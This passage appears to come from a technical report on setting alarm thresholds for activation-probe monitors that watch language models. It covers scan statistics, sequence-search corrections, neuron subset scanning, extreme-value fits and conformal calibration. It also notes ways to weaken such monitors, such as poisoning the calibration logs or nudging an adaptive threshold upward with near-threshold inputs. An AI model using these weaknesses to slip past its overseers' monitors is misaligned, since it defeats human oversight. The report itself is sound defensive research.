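$$R_0 \approx 1-e^{-\Lambda}, \qquad \Lambda = (n-w+1)\,\frac{z}{w}\,\varphi(z)\,\nu\!\left(z\sqrt{2/w}\right)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The factor $\nu(x)$, roughly $e^{-0.583x}$ for small $x$, corrects for the window moving in whole tokens rather than continuously. $\Lambda$ is the expected number of separate clumps of crossings. The formula treats these clumps, rather than the windows in them, as rare independent events.

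For 1,000 tokens, 50-token windows and a threshold of 3.54, the formula gives an FPR of 3.31%. Fang and Siegmund found 3.34% in 10,000 simulations. Treating all 951 windows as independent would give 17.6%, and counting only the 20 non-overlapping ones would give 0.4%. Crossings come in clumps of nearly six windows, so the scan has a low extremal index even though the token scores are independent. At a threshold of 3.88, where the FPR is 1%, the 951 windows are equivalent to about 190 independent ones. The approximation is less accurate at low thresholds. At 2.83 it gives 24.3%, while their simulations gave 26.2%. Doubling the length to 2,000 tokens with a threshold of 3.54 raises the FPR to 6.7%.

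Another approximation, which Noonan and Zhigljavsky credit to Joseph Glaz and co-workers, extrapolates from short texts to long ones. Let $F_1$ be the probability of no crossing while the window slides by one window length, and $F_2$ the probability of none while it slides by two. Each further window length then multiplies the probability of no alarm by $F_2/F_1$:

$$R_0 \approx 1-F_2\left(\frac{F_2}{F_1}\right)^{T-2}, \qquad T = \frac{n-w}{w}$$

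Noonan and Zhigljavsky call this very accurate for thresholds up to about 3, but a monitor would need it to be accurate above that. Their own method replaces the sliding window with a continuous process, then corrects for the window moving in whole-token steps. This correction still matters with windows of 1,000 tokens. The method stays accurate when the weights within the window are unequal, as they are in many moving averages.

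Fang and Siegmund assume that scores are independent and come from one known distribution in an exponential family, a class that includes the normal and binomial distributions. The normal version also needs the normal curve to be accurate far into the tail, and Zhang, Yakir and Siegmund (2014) advise scepticism about thresholds that depend on this. Averaging scores brings their distribution closer to normal mostly near the middle. If token scores follow an exponential distribution, shifted to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a 50-token window crosses 3.88 with a probability of 0.036%, seven times the normal figure.

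Dependence between token scores is a bigger problem. Suppose neighbouring harmless scores have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further token. The standard deviation of a 50-token sum is then 1.7 times as large as under independence. A threshold of 3.88, set assuming independence, is now only 2.3 true standard deviations above the mean, so each harmless window crosses it 1.2% of the time instead of 0.005%. Averaging also helps less because the noise cancels less. The z-score of the harmful passage falls from 7.1 to 4.1, and a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to 1.8. Because activations share so much with their context, an operator should measure the standard deviation of window means on benign text instead of dividing the single-token value by $\sqrt{w}$. *Scan statistic tail probability assessment based on process covariance and window size* (2013) takes a similar approach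 in theory, deriving the covariance of the moving sums from the covariance of the original sequence.

### Searching over window lengths

Harmful passages vary in length, so a monitor might try every window of every length. An input of 1,000 tokens contains about 500,000 windows. Walther and Perry (2020), in *Calibrating the scan statistic*, study this search for independent normal scores. They convert each window to a z-score, so that different lengths are comparable, and take the highest. At an FPR of 10%, the threshold is 4.14 for 1,000 tokens, 4.71 for 10,000 and 5.21 for 100,000. For 1,000 tokens, testing only single tokens would need a threshold of 3.71, so searching every window raises it by 0.43 standard deviations. The 500,000 windows need about the same threshold as 6,000 independent z-scores.

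A single threshold for all lengths is stricter than necessary for long windows. There are about $n/w$ separate windows of length $w$, and Walther and Perry explain that their highest z-score tends to be near $\sqrt{2\ln(n/w)}$. For 1,000 tokens, that is 3.7 for single tokens but only 2.4 for 50-token windows. Short windows therefore cause most of the false alarms and determine the threshold. A long passage then has to exceed a level that harmless windows of its length hardly ever reach.

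Dümbgen and Spokoiny proposed a remedy in 2001, which is to subtract a penalty that shrinks as the window gets longer and then take the maximum:

$$\max_I\left(z_I-\sqrt{2\ln\frac{e\,n}{|I|}}\right)$$

Here $I$ is a window, $|I|$ is its length in tokens and $z_I$ is its z-score. In large samples, this rule detects signals of every length as well as any test could, even one given the length in advance. In practice, it makes short signals harder to find. Walther and Perry report that, for 1,000 tokens and an FPR of 10%, the threshold for a single token rises from 4.14 to 5.09. Longer windows have lower thresholds, which their figures imply are 3.9 for 50 tokens and 3.4 for 200 tokens.

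Walther and Perry also measured the weakest signal that each rule detects 80% of the time on inputs of a million tokens, at an FPR of 10%. Converted to z-scores, this signal rises from 6.3 without the penalty to 7.0 with it for a single token, but falls from 6.2 to 5.4 for a passage of 1,000 tokens. For single tokens, the penalty reduces sensitivity as much as searching about 126 times as many tokens would. *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (2021) likewise warns that overcorrecting can let large windows dominate at the expense of very small ones.

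Walther and Perry prefer a flatter penalty, adapted from work by Sharpnack and Arias-Castro, which multiplies the fraction inside the logarithm by $(1+\ln|I|)^2$. It raises the threshold only slightly for the shortest windows and still lowers it considerably for longer ones. Two more of their methods don't require normal scores, so they suit probes better. The blocked scan groups windows whose lengths are within a factor of two of each other. All windows in a group share a threshold, and each group gets a share of the permitted FPR proportional to the harmonic sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The Bonferroni scan tests only a sparse selection of windows and divides the permitted FPR among them. It needs no simulation and works under any dependence between windows.

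A monitor can get most of the benefit by scanning only a few window lengths. If it uses the four in the table above and allows each an FPR of 0.25%, the total FPR can't exceed 1%. The threshold for single tokens rises from 4.26 to 4.56, and the threshold for 50-token windows rises from 3.88 to 4.23. Assuming independent normal scores as before, this monitor would catch both the token at 8 and the 50-token passage almost every time.

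### The correction for length in sequence search

Biologists have used a length correction of this kind for decades. To find relatives of a new protein, they compare its chain of amino acids with the chains in a database. Each aligned pair of amino acids gets a score, which is positive if the pair is more common in related proteins than by chance. The search program adds up the scores along each stretch and keeps the best-scoring stretches, whatever their length. Longer chains offer more places for a good match to arise by chance. Samuel Karlin and Stephen Altschul published the standard correction in 1990:

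$$E = K m n\, e^{-\lambda S}$$

$E$ is the expected number of chance matches that score at least $S$, and $m$ and $n$ are the lengths of the two chains. According to *The sequence alignment problem*, $K$ accounts for the effective number of possible alignments and $\lambda$ for the scoring system. The probability of at least one such match is $1-e^{-E}$. According to *The Statistics of Sequence Similarity Scores*, a guide from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, an $E$ of 3 gives a probability of 95%, and when $E$ is below 0.01, it is nearly identical to the probability.

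The guide also rescales raw scores into bits, $S' = (\lambda S-\ln K)/\ln 2$, which reduces the formula to $E = mn\,2^{-S'}$. When two proteins of 250 amino acids each are compared, a match must score 22.6 bits for an $E$ of 0.01. The search program BLAST treats a whole database as one long sequence. If the database holds 50 million amino acids, a match for the same protein must score 40.2 bits for the same $E$, and a database ten times larger adds 3.3 bits.

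A monitor searches one text rather than comparing two, so $mn$ becomes $n$. For the shift of 1 in the earlier example, the natural score for each token is $x_t-\tfrac{1}{2}$, where $x_t$ is the probe's standardised output. This is the logarithm of how much more likely the output is in a harmful passage than in harmless text. For this score $\lambda$ is 1, and Fang and Siegmund's formula for searches over windows of any length gives a $K$ of about 0.16. An FPR of 1% then requires a total of 9.6 on inputs of 1,000 tokens and 16.6 on inputs of a million. The 50-token passage contributes 25 on average. The monitor doesn't have to list all the windows, because it can update a single number at each token:

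$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1}+x_t-\tfrac{1}{2}), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

$W_t$ is the highest total of any stretch that ends at token $t$, or zero if all the totals are negative. This procedure is called CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 to detect changes in a stream of data.

The Karlin–Altschul formula rests on assumptions that activations don't meet. It assumes that the letters of a sequence are drawn independently with fixed frequencies, whereas activations depend on context and topic. It also requires the average score of a random pair to be negative, because otherwise the total would grow with length even for unrelated sequences. A harmless chemistry lecture could violate this condition. If a probe's standardised outputs average 0.6 on the lecture, each token adds 0.1 on average, and the total over 1,000 tokens is about 100, ten times the threshold. Finally, the formula needs a positive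 $\lambda$ for which $e^{\lambda s}$ averages 1 over random scores $s$. If the scores have a power-law upper tail, that average is infinite for every positive $\lambda$, so the formula doesn't apply.

Protein searches have a problem similar to that of the chemistry lecture. The NCBI guide says that up to a quarter of amino acids lie in regions with a heavily biased composition, where high scores mean little, and BLAST filters these regions out before searching. No general theory covers alignments with gaps, but many computational experiments suggest that the same formula holds if $K$ and $\lambda$ are estimated from data. The search program FASTA estimates them from the scores of real database sequences, most of which are unrelated to the query. An operator could likewise fit the two constants to benign text and check whether the formula predicts how often long texts cross the threshold.

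### Searching over subsets of neurons

Subset scanning searches over groups of neurons (the individual numbers in an activation) rather than windows of neighbouring tokens, and looks for a group whose values are jointly unusual. It needs benign examples but no harmful ones, and it doesn't require choosing a concept direction. Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* and use it to find computer-generated images.

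The method begins by recording each neuron's values on $B$ benign reference inputs. For a new input, it computes an empirical p-value for neuron $j$, which is roughly the share of reference values at least as high as the new value $a_j$:

$$p_j = \frac{1+\#\{b : a_{bj}\ge a_j\}}{B+1}$$

With 999 reference inputs, a value that four of them match or exceed has a p-value of 0.005, and the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. On benign inputs, a neuron's p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of its activations.

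Next, the method measures whether a subset of neurons has too many small p-values. If $N_\alpha$ of its $N$ p-values are below a level $\alpha$, two common measures are

$$\text{Berk–Jones} = N\left[\frac{N_\alpha}{N}\ln\frac{N_\alpha/N}{\alpha}+\left(1-\frac{N_\alpha}{N}\right)\ln\frac{1-N_\alpha/N}{1-\alpha}\right]$$

$$\text{Higher criticism} = \frac{|N_\alpha-N\alpha|}{\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

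Higher criticism measures how many standard deviations $N_\alpha$ lies from its expected value. Berk–Jones is a log-likelihood ratio for the same comparison. The search then looks for the subset and $\alpha$ with the highest score.

A layer of 768 neurons has about $10^{231}$ subsets, too many to try. But for a given $\alpha$, the best subset always consists of the $k$ top-ranked neurons, for some $k$. Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, use this property to scan one input at a time. They sort the neurons from smallest to largest p-value and score the first one, the first two and so on, which leaves only 768 subsets. To scan a group of inputs, Cintas and colleagues alternate between finding the best neurons for the current inputs and the best inputs for the current neurons. This search can stop at a local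 maximum, so they restart it from several random subsets.

For a single input, the Berk–Jones score of the $k$ smallest p-values reduces to $k\ln(1/p_{(k)})$, where $p_{(k)}$ is the largest of them. Even if all 768 p-values are evenly spread, as they should be on harmless text, the search finds a subset of about 283 neurons with a score of about 283. To calibrate the maximum, the operator runs the whole search, including the choice of $\alpha$, on other benign inputs and sets the threshold from their maximum scores. These inputs must come from outside the reference set, because a reference value would be compared with itself.

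*In Machina N400* (2025), a study of how the language model Phi-2 responds to sentences with semantic violations, uses permutations for the same purpose. It gives each cluster of effects a p-value equal to the share of permutations whose largest cluster was stronger.

Calibration corrects the false positive rate but doesn't restore the sensitivity lost by searching. Suppose a harmful input pushes 33 of the 768 neurons below a p-value of 0.05, so about 70 are below it instead of the expected 38. If neurons vary independently, a simple count at that level is 5.2 standard deviations above normal. But the best Berk–Jones score rises only from 283 to about 306, which is less than two standard deviations. The search selects a level of about 0.3, where hundreds of ordinary neurons obscure the 33. A lower cap on the level $\alpha$ would help. Akinwande and colleagues set theirs at 0.5 and suggest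 tuning it.

Akinwande and colleagues tested the method on recordings that an attacker had subtly altered to make a speech recogniser produce a chosen transcript. They used 800 clean recordings as the reference, then compared 90 altered recordings with another 200 clean ones. On one collection of speech, the AUROC was 0.982 in one layer of the recogniser and 0.038 in another, where the altered recordings almost always looked less anomalous than the clean ones. An operator without examples of attacks couldn't tell which layer to trust. Akinwande and colleagues also cut all the recordings to the same length, so we can't tell from this experiment how false alarms change with length.

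Scanning groups works much better than scanning single inputs. In *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning*, Cintas, Das and colleagues (2022) scanned activations to detect images from a generator they had modified to be more creative. Across three sets of small images, the AUROC was 0.949 to 0.998 for telling groups containing 10% to 50% creative images from ordinary groups, but only 0.531 to 0.626 for single images. The method may therefore suit an audit of many logged conversations better than a monitor that must judge each conversation as it happens.

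In 2023, Rateike, Cintas and colleagues applied group scanning to language models in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*. Each of their test sets had 800 statements about cities, such as "Nakuru is a city in Kenya", and 10% of the statements were false. The method used only true statements as a reference. Activations for false statements could be unusually high or low, so one version searched in each direction separately and combined the results. For comparison, they trained a classifier on 1,739 false statements and a similar number of true ones about other topics. The table gives averages over ten test sets.

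| Model and layer | Method | Share of flagged statements that were false | Share of false statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 10 | Scan in both directions | 9% | 61% |
| BERT, layer 10 | Trained classifier | 10% | 73% |
| OPT, layer 20 | Scan in both directions | 45% | 61% |
| OPT, layer 20 | Trained classifier | 33% | 74% |
| OPT, layer 24 | Scan in both directions | 69% | 42% |
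| OPT, layer 24 | Trained classifier | 27% | 75% |

For BERT, a small model from 2018, neither method did better than flagging statements at random, which would be correct 10% of the time. For OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, the scan roughly matched the classifier without using any examples of false statements. But at layer 20 it flagged about 8% of the true statements, far too many for a monitor that processes mostly harmless text. At layer 24, the share of flagged statements that were false varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points.

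More recently, the group has used subset scanning to study models rather than to raise alarms. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find which last-layer activations in Llama 3 respond to statements of particular political views, and how much the sets for different views overlap.

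## Extreme-value models for setting very high thresholds

Suppose an operator can accept one false alarm in 10,000 benign inputs and has 2,000 benign inputs for calibration. A threshold at the highest of the 2,000 scores would be too low, because a new input from the same source has a 1 in 2,001 chance of scoring higher than all of them, about five times the permitted rate. Methods that only rank the calibration scores can't set a higher finite threshold. As Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) explain in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, when the permitted rate is below $1/(n+1)$ for $n$ calibration scores, the usual rule of this kind returns an infinite threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

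Extreme-value theory gives a finite threshold by assuming that the tail of the null distribution continues regularly beyond the data. Hydrologists use it to estimate floods higher than any on record.

### Two limit laws

Take a block of independent scores from one distribution, keep the highest, and repeat for many blocks. As the blocks grow, the distribution of these maxima may settle into a fixed form, once someone has shifted and rescaled them suitably. Fisher and Tippett, and later Gnedenko, showed that the only possible form is the generalized extreme-value (GEV) distribution:

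$$\Pr(M \le x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

The location $\mu$ describes roughly where the maxima lie, the scale $\sigma$ how far they spread, and the shape $\xi$ how heavy the tail is. The result plays the same role for maxima as the central limit theorem does for averages. For a monitor that takes a maximum over tokens, the natural block is one input.

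A related theorem from the 1970s, by Balkema, de Haan and Pickands, describes every score above a high level $u$ instead of one maximum per block. The amount by which such a score exceeds $u$ approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

$$\Pr(S > u+y \mid S > u) \approx \left(1+\xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma_u}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The shape $\xi$ is the same in both formulas. When it is zero, they become $\exp(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\sigma})$ and $e^{-y/\sigma_u}$.

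A negative $\xi$ means that scores have an upper bound, $\sigma_u/|\xi|$ above the level. With $\xi=0$ the tail falls off roughly exponentially, and exponential and normal scores both have this shape in the limit of a high level. A positive $\xi$ means a power law with exponent $1/\xi$, so the tail $x^{-4}$ in the earlier table of thresholds has $\xi=0.25$. A heavy tail can require a threshold so high that the detector becomes useless. For this reason, Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) assume in *Extreme Binary Classification* that $\xi$ is not positive. They use the theory to limit missed positives rather than false alarms, but the mathematics is the same with the classes exchanged.

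### From benign scores to a threshold

The simplest data to fit are the maximum scores of the calibration inputs, because a burst of high scores within one input then counts once. An operator with few but long inputs may prefer to fit token scores, which first need declustering. Declustering groups crossings of $u$ that lie within a chosen gap of each other and keeps only the highest score in each cluster, its peak. The agent whose 40 crossings fell in 20 inputs would have 20 peaks if each input held a single cluster. The fitted GPD then describes the peaks, and the operator also needs their rate, here one per 10,000 tokens.

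The level $u$ is hard to choose because a high one leaves few exceedances to fit, while a low one includes ordinary scores that carry little information about the tail. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing it and found none entirely satisfactory. In their simulations, the level that gave the most accurate estimate of the 99.9% quantile usually lay between the 87% and 90% quantiles. They recommend using at least about 20 exceedances whatever the sample size, and a smaller fraction of the data as the sample grows.

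They also tried the procedures on 3,311 rainy summer days in Padua, recorded over 139 years. Fourteen procedures that fit a GPD or an extension of it chose levels from 14 to 53 mm and estimated the 100-year rainfall at 108 to 125 mm. Procedures that assume a power-law tail, most of which use the Hill estimator, gave estimates from 48 to 348 mm. These differences arose without extrapolating beyond the data, since the record is longer than 100 years.

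Several plots help to check a fit:

- A quantile plot sets the ordered exceedances against the values that the fitted GPD predicts. The points should lie near a straight line, including the few at the top, where the uncertainty is greatest.
- A stability plot repeats the fit at higher and higher levels. If the GPD holds above $u$, it also holds above any higher level $v$, with the same $\xi$ and a scale of $\sigma_u+\xi(v-u)$, so the estimates of $\xi$ should stay level.
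- A mean-excess plot shows the average exceedance at each level, which should follow a straight line with slope $\xi/(1-\xi)$.

A flat stability plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring estimates use mostly the same scores.

Once the fit looks sound, the threshold for a permitted FPR of $\alpha$ is

$$\tau = u+\frac{\sigma_u}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\zeta}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi}-1\right]$$

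where $\zeta$ is the share of inputs whose maximum exceeds $u$. For $\xi=0$ this becomes $u+\sigma_u\ln(\zeta/\alpha)$. With $u$ at the 95% quantile of 2,000 maxima, 100 inputs exceed it. A target of one false alarm in 10,000 then puts the threshold 3.6 $\sigma_u$ above $u$ if $\xi$ is −0.2, 6.2 $\sigma_u$ above it if $\xi$ is 0, and 12.3 $\sigma_u$ above it if $\xi$ is 0.2.

These cases are hard to tell apart with only a hundred exceedances. The standard error of $\xi$ is about $(1+\xi)$ divided by the square root of the number of exceedances, so an estimate of 0 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.2. Fits that overestimate $\xi$ tend to underestimate $\sigma_u$, which narrows the plausible range of thresholds to roughly 4 to 10 $\sigma_u$ above $u$. To halve the standard error, the operator would need four times as many exceedances.

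Pasche and colleagues handle this uncertainty by setting the threshold at the upper end of a confidence interval. They split the permitted rate $\alpha$ into $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, then compute an interval that contains the $(1-\alpha_1)$ quantile with probability $1-\alpha_2$. If the interval is valid, a new score exceeds its upper end with probability at most $\alpha_1+\alpha_2$. For a target of 0.01%, an even split would give a 99.995% confidence interval for the 99.995% quantile.

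In their simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration scores, the plain GPD estimate was often too low when data were scarce. The upper end of an interval based on the profile likelihood met the target in nearly every scenario, but often gave thresholds that were higher than necessary. But with only 1,000 scores and a target of one in 100,000, the interval calculation failed in up to 85% of runs. Changing the level $u$ slightly often fixed this. When it doesn't, they suggest using a bootstrap interval, which is computed by resampling the data.

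Another way to reduce the uncertainty is to fix $\xi$ at zero, which leaves only the average exceedance to estimate. Pugh, Fosdick and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, did this for COVID-19 antibody tests. They had 445 samples without antibodies and wanted a cutoff that only 0.5% of such samples would exceed. For one of the tests, about 3% exceeded the cutoff from a normal curve fitted to all 445 samples, while 0.7% exceeded the cutoff from an exponential tail fitted to the top 10%. The exponential tail's higher cutoff detected only 27% of the samples with antibodies, compared with 77% for the normal curve's. Fixing $\xi$ at zero can also set the threshold too low if the tail is in fact a power law.

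The last step is to test the threshold on benign inputs that were not used in the fit. This test can detect a bad threshold much more easily than it can confirm a good one. If none of $n$ inputs triggers an alarm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the FPR is about $3/n$. For 2,000 inputs, that limit is 0.15%, fifteen times the target of 0.01%. Confirming the target would take about 30,000 inputs without an alarm. The operator can learn more from the same 2,000 inputs by also counting how many exceed the fitted thresholds for FPRs of 1% and 0.2%. If the fit is good, the counts should be about 20 and 4.

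Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) describe a similar procedure in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, a position paper on monitors for vehicles, robots and other physical systems. They say the held-out test should be run only once and warn against applying a standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the data used to fit the parameters. Even with these precautions, they call the result "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". The threshold still depends on the choice of level, the treatment of dependence, and whether deployment resembles calibration.

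### Extending the fit to longer inputs

Many benign inputs are short, while the ones that worry an operator may be very long. A GEV fit to short inputs extends to longer ones by a simple rule. An input $r$ times as long stays below $x$ only if all $r$ of its stretches do. If the stretches are independent and alike, the probability of this is the short-input probability raised to the power $r$. The result is another GEV distribution with the same shape and

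$$\mu_r = \mu+\sigma\,\frac{r^{\xi}-1}{\xi},\qquad \sigma_r=\sigma r^{\xi}$$

For $\xi=0$, the location rises by $\sigma\ln r$ and the scale stays the same. Clustering of neighbouring tokens doesn't invalidate the rule, because the maxima from the shorter inputs already reflect it. The next table shows the thresholds the rule gives for inputs 100 times as long, measured from the original $\mu$ in units of the original $\sigma$.

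| Shape $\xi$ | Rise in location | Threshold for an FPR of 1%, short inputs | Threshold for an FPR of 1%, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 26.5 |

The first two columns of numbers nearly agree because a score that one short input in 100 exceeds is also a typical maximum over 100 short inputs. The last column also depends on the change in scale. With $\xi=0.2$, the maxima of long inputs spread 2.5 times as widely as those of short ones, so the threshold has to rise by $19\sigma$, although the location rises by only $7.6\sigma$.

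Small errors in $\xi$ cause large errors in the FPR. Suppose the operator assumes $\xi=0$ but the true value is 0.1, with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ correct. On short inputs, the threshold of 4.6 then gives an FPR of 2.2% instead of 1%, a difference that a modest test set might not reveal. On long inputs, the threshold of 9.2 gives 14%. If the true value is 0.2, the two rates are 3.8% and 42%. Overestimating $\xi$ reduces sensitivity. If the true value is $-0.2$, no benign score can exceed $\mu+5\sigma$, so the threshold of 9.2 would miss every harmful score between 5 and 9.2 while preventing no more false alarms than a threshold of 5.

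The rule also assumes that a long text behaves like many short ones drawn at random, which is rarely true. In the earlier example with two kinds of input, applying the rule to the 1,000-token rate gives a predicted FPR of 47% at 100,000 tokens, but the true rate was 2.0%. An operator who followed the rule would raise the threshold far more than necessary.

Changes in the score distribution along the text can cause the opposite error. Lubana and colleagues found that the statistics of activations depend on position, and a calibration set of short inputs contains no late positions. If harmless scores late in a text are one $\sigma$ higher and the tail is exponential, they cross the threshold 2.7 times as often as the fit predicts. An operator can check for both problems by fitting the maxima of the first 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens of the same long texts. With $\xi=0$, each doubling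 should add 0.69 $\sigma$ to the location. If the increase shrinks or grows from one doubling to the next, the fits give little support for a forecast at a million tokens.

### Normal scores, mixed topics and sigmoids

The two theorems describe limits, and real data can be far from them. The limiting shape for normal scores is 0, but Belzile and Davison note that convergence is so slow that the shape is negative in practice. At 3.09 standard deviations, which one normal score in 1,000 exceeds, the tail behaves locally like a GPD with a shape of about −0.08. Even at the level that only one score in 100 million exceeds, the local shape is −0.03.

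This matters when an operator extends a fit from 1,000 independent normal scores per input to a million. The correct threshold for an FPR of 1% is then 5.61. Setting the shape parameter to its theoretical limit of 0 gives a threshold of 6.51 and an FPR of 0.004%, while keeping the local shape of −0.08 gives 5.30 and an FPR of nearly 6%. Both calculations assume perfect knowledge of the scores around 3.09, so more data there would not correct either error. Convergence is also slow for lognormal scores, which Gruffaz and colleagues exclude from their main guarantee for that reason.

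Mixed topics are harder to handle. As in the earlier example, a calibration set can miss a rare group of risky inputs, and a perfect fit to the other inputs wouldn't reveal that the group exists. If two or three risky inputs appear in the set, they sit at the top of the quantile plot and change the shape of a single GPD fitted to all the exceedances. Gruffaz and colleagues suggest clustering the data before fitting when scores have several peaks. A monitor would then need a separate fit for each topic or source of traffic, with fewer exceedances in each.

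Tail fits are sensitive to wrong labels because they depend on so few scores. An unnoticed attack in a log of supposedly benign conversations is likely to have one of the highest scores, which raises the threshold and makes similar attacks harder to detect.

A sigmoid changes the tail that the operator has to fit, although it doesn't affect which inputs cross the threshold. Near the top of the range, one minus the squashed score is approximately $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the raw score. If the raw scores have an exponential tail with an average exceedance of $\beta$, the squashed scores have a GPD shape of $\xi=-\beta$. An ordinary value such as $\beta=1$ gives $\xi=-1$, but the usual standard errors require $\xi>-1/2$. If the raw scores have a power-law tail, the squashed scores don't approach any GPD. Rounding adds to the problem by creating ties among the highest scores.

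The operator can avoid the sigmoid's compression of high scores by fitting the extreme-value model to the raw scores. If a monitor averages scores after the sigmoid, as in the work of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, the operator can apply the inverse sigmoid to the average. This spreads out the highest scores again, and the same inputs cross the threshold as long as it is transformed in the same way.

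### Updating the threshold as data arrive

A threshold fitted once will go out of date as users and models change. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, introduced a method called SPOT that refits the tail continuously. It starts with about 1,000 observations, sets $u$ at their 98% quantile, fits a GPD and computes the score that a new observation should exceed with a small probability $q$. Each new score then has one of three consequences:

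- Above the alarm threshold, it raises an alarm and stays out of the fit.
- Between $u$ and the alarm threshold, it joins the exceedances, and SPOT computes a new threshold.
- Below $u$, it only adds to the count of observations.

With $q$ set to 0.1%, the estimated thresholds approached the true value of 3.09 as a stream of independent normal noise grew to 15,000 values. About 15 of those values should exceed 3.09, so the true threshold lies well within the range of the data.

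A more realistic test used recorded internet traffic in which attackers scan networks for open ports. Siffer and colleagues calibrated SPOT on 1,000 time windows of 50 milliseconds from one day and ran it on the next day with $q$ at 0.01%. It caught 86% of the malicious connections, with a false positive rate of just under 4%. That rate isn't comparable to $q$, because $q$ applies to windows and the false positive rate to individual connections. SPOT also assumes independent observations, so an operator using it on a language model would do better to apply $q$ to each alarm unit's maximum than to single tokens.

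Leaving alarms out of the fit keeps the attacks that trigger them from distorting the tail, but it also removes the highest benign scores, which biases the threshold downwards. An attacker can still push the threshold up by repeatedly sending inputs that score just below it, because these add large exceedances to the fit.

For data that drift, a variant called DSPOT subtracts a moving average of recent normal scores and applies SPOT to what remains. On satellite measurements of a magnetic field, its upper threshold stayed too high after the upward peaks became rarer, because DSPOT never discards old exceedances. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent exceedances, which makes the method adapt faster but leaves fewer scores for estimating $\xi$.

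Pasche and colleagues forecast the flow of the river Aare in Bern one day ahead and handled seasonal change by giving more weight to calibration data from the same time of year. With ten years of calibration data and a permitted rate of one day in 10,000, they stayed within the target for every forecasting model over 38 years of test data. Only 1.4 exceedances would be expected in that time, so this is weak evidence about the exact rate. They left out the data after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed too much. A new model release could change probe scores as abruptly, and weighting the old scores would not help if none of them resembled the new ones.

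### Use with language models

No published work appears to have set the threshold of a language-model probe by fitting a GEV distribution or a GPD. The nearest applications concern model behaviour rather than monitor scores. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses extreme-value theory to predict how the risk of a rare behaviour grows with the number of queries a deployed model receives. It estimates how likely each evaluation query is to elicit the behaviour and extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities. The paper leaves testing the fit of the extreme-value distribution and estimating the forecasts' error margins to future work.

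*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how likely each of 7,725 queries (309 originals with 25 paraphrases each) is to produce a harmful answer, then uses 30% of them to predict the worst risk among the rest. The predictions were reliable at several levels of harm. They use the formula for independent samples, in which the chance that at least one of $n$ queries has a risk above $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$, where $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with a risk of at most $\tau$. The independence assumption suits separate queries much better than the tokens of one long conversation.

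## Setting the threshold from the maxima of benign inputs

An operator with enough benign inputs can run the monitor on each one exactly as in deployment, with every token, every concept and the same aggregation rule. The operator then records the highest score from each input and sets the threshold at a high quantile of those scores. This method doesn't require modeling the tail of the scores or estimating the effective number of looks.

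Setting the threshold from the maxima of benign inputs makes any correction for dependence between scores unnecessary. If neighbouring tokens tend to cross the threshold together, or if the probes for threats and blackmail respond to the same words, they do so in the calibration inputs too, and the recorded maxima already reflect it. Each input contributes a single draw from the null distribution of the maximum, even if it produces a million dependent scores. The method uses only the order of these draws, so heavy tails don't invalidate it.

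The alternative is to calibrate each position separately and divide the permitted FPR among them. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for image generators that sometimes reproduce their training images. Its monitor checks a score at each of 18 steps. Dividing an FPR of 5% among the steps leaves 0.28% for each, and estimating a quantile that high takes at least 359 benign runs. Calibrating the maximum takes 19. For a monitor that reads 1,000 tokens with a permitted FPR of 1%, calibrating each position separately would take 99,999 benign runs, and calibrating the maximum would take 99.

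Each maximum has to be taken over a whole alarm unit. In one of Gao's tests, the unit was a task that the agent attempted ten times, so the ten attempts together gave one calibration value.

### An average guarantee and a confidence guarantee

Suppose the operator has $n$ benign maxima and permits an FPR of $\alpha$. The conformal rule, which comes from a branch of statistics called conformal prediction, sorts them from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the $k$-th:

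$$\tau = Z_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 2,000 benign inputs and a permitted FPR of 1%, $k$ is 1,981, so the threshold is the 20th highest maximum.

The proof assumes that the calibration inputs and the next benign input are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. The next input's maximum is then equally likely to have any rank among all $n+1$ maxima. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top $n+1-k$, which has probability $(n+1-k)/(n+1)$, here 20 in 2,001. The choice of $k$ keeps this probability at or below $\alpha$.

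This rate is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives the distribution of the true FPR for a single set. If the scores are continuous, it is a beta distribution with parameters $n+1-k$ and $k$. Among calibration sets of 2,000 inputs, 95% give a true FPR between 0.61% and 1.48%, and 47% give one above the permitted 1%.

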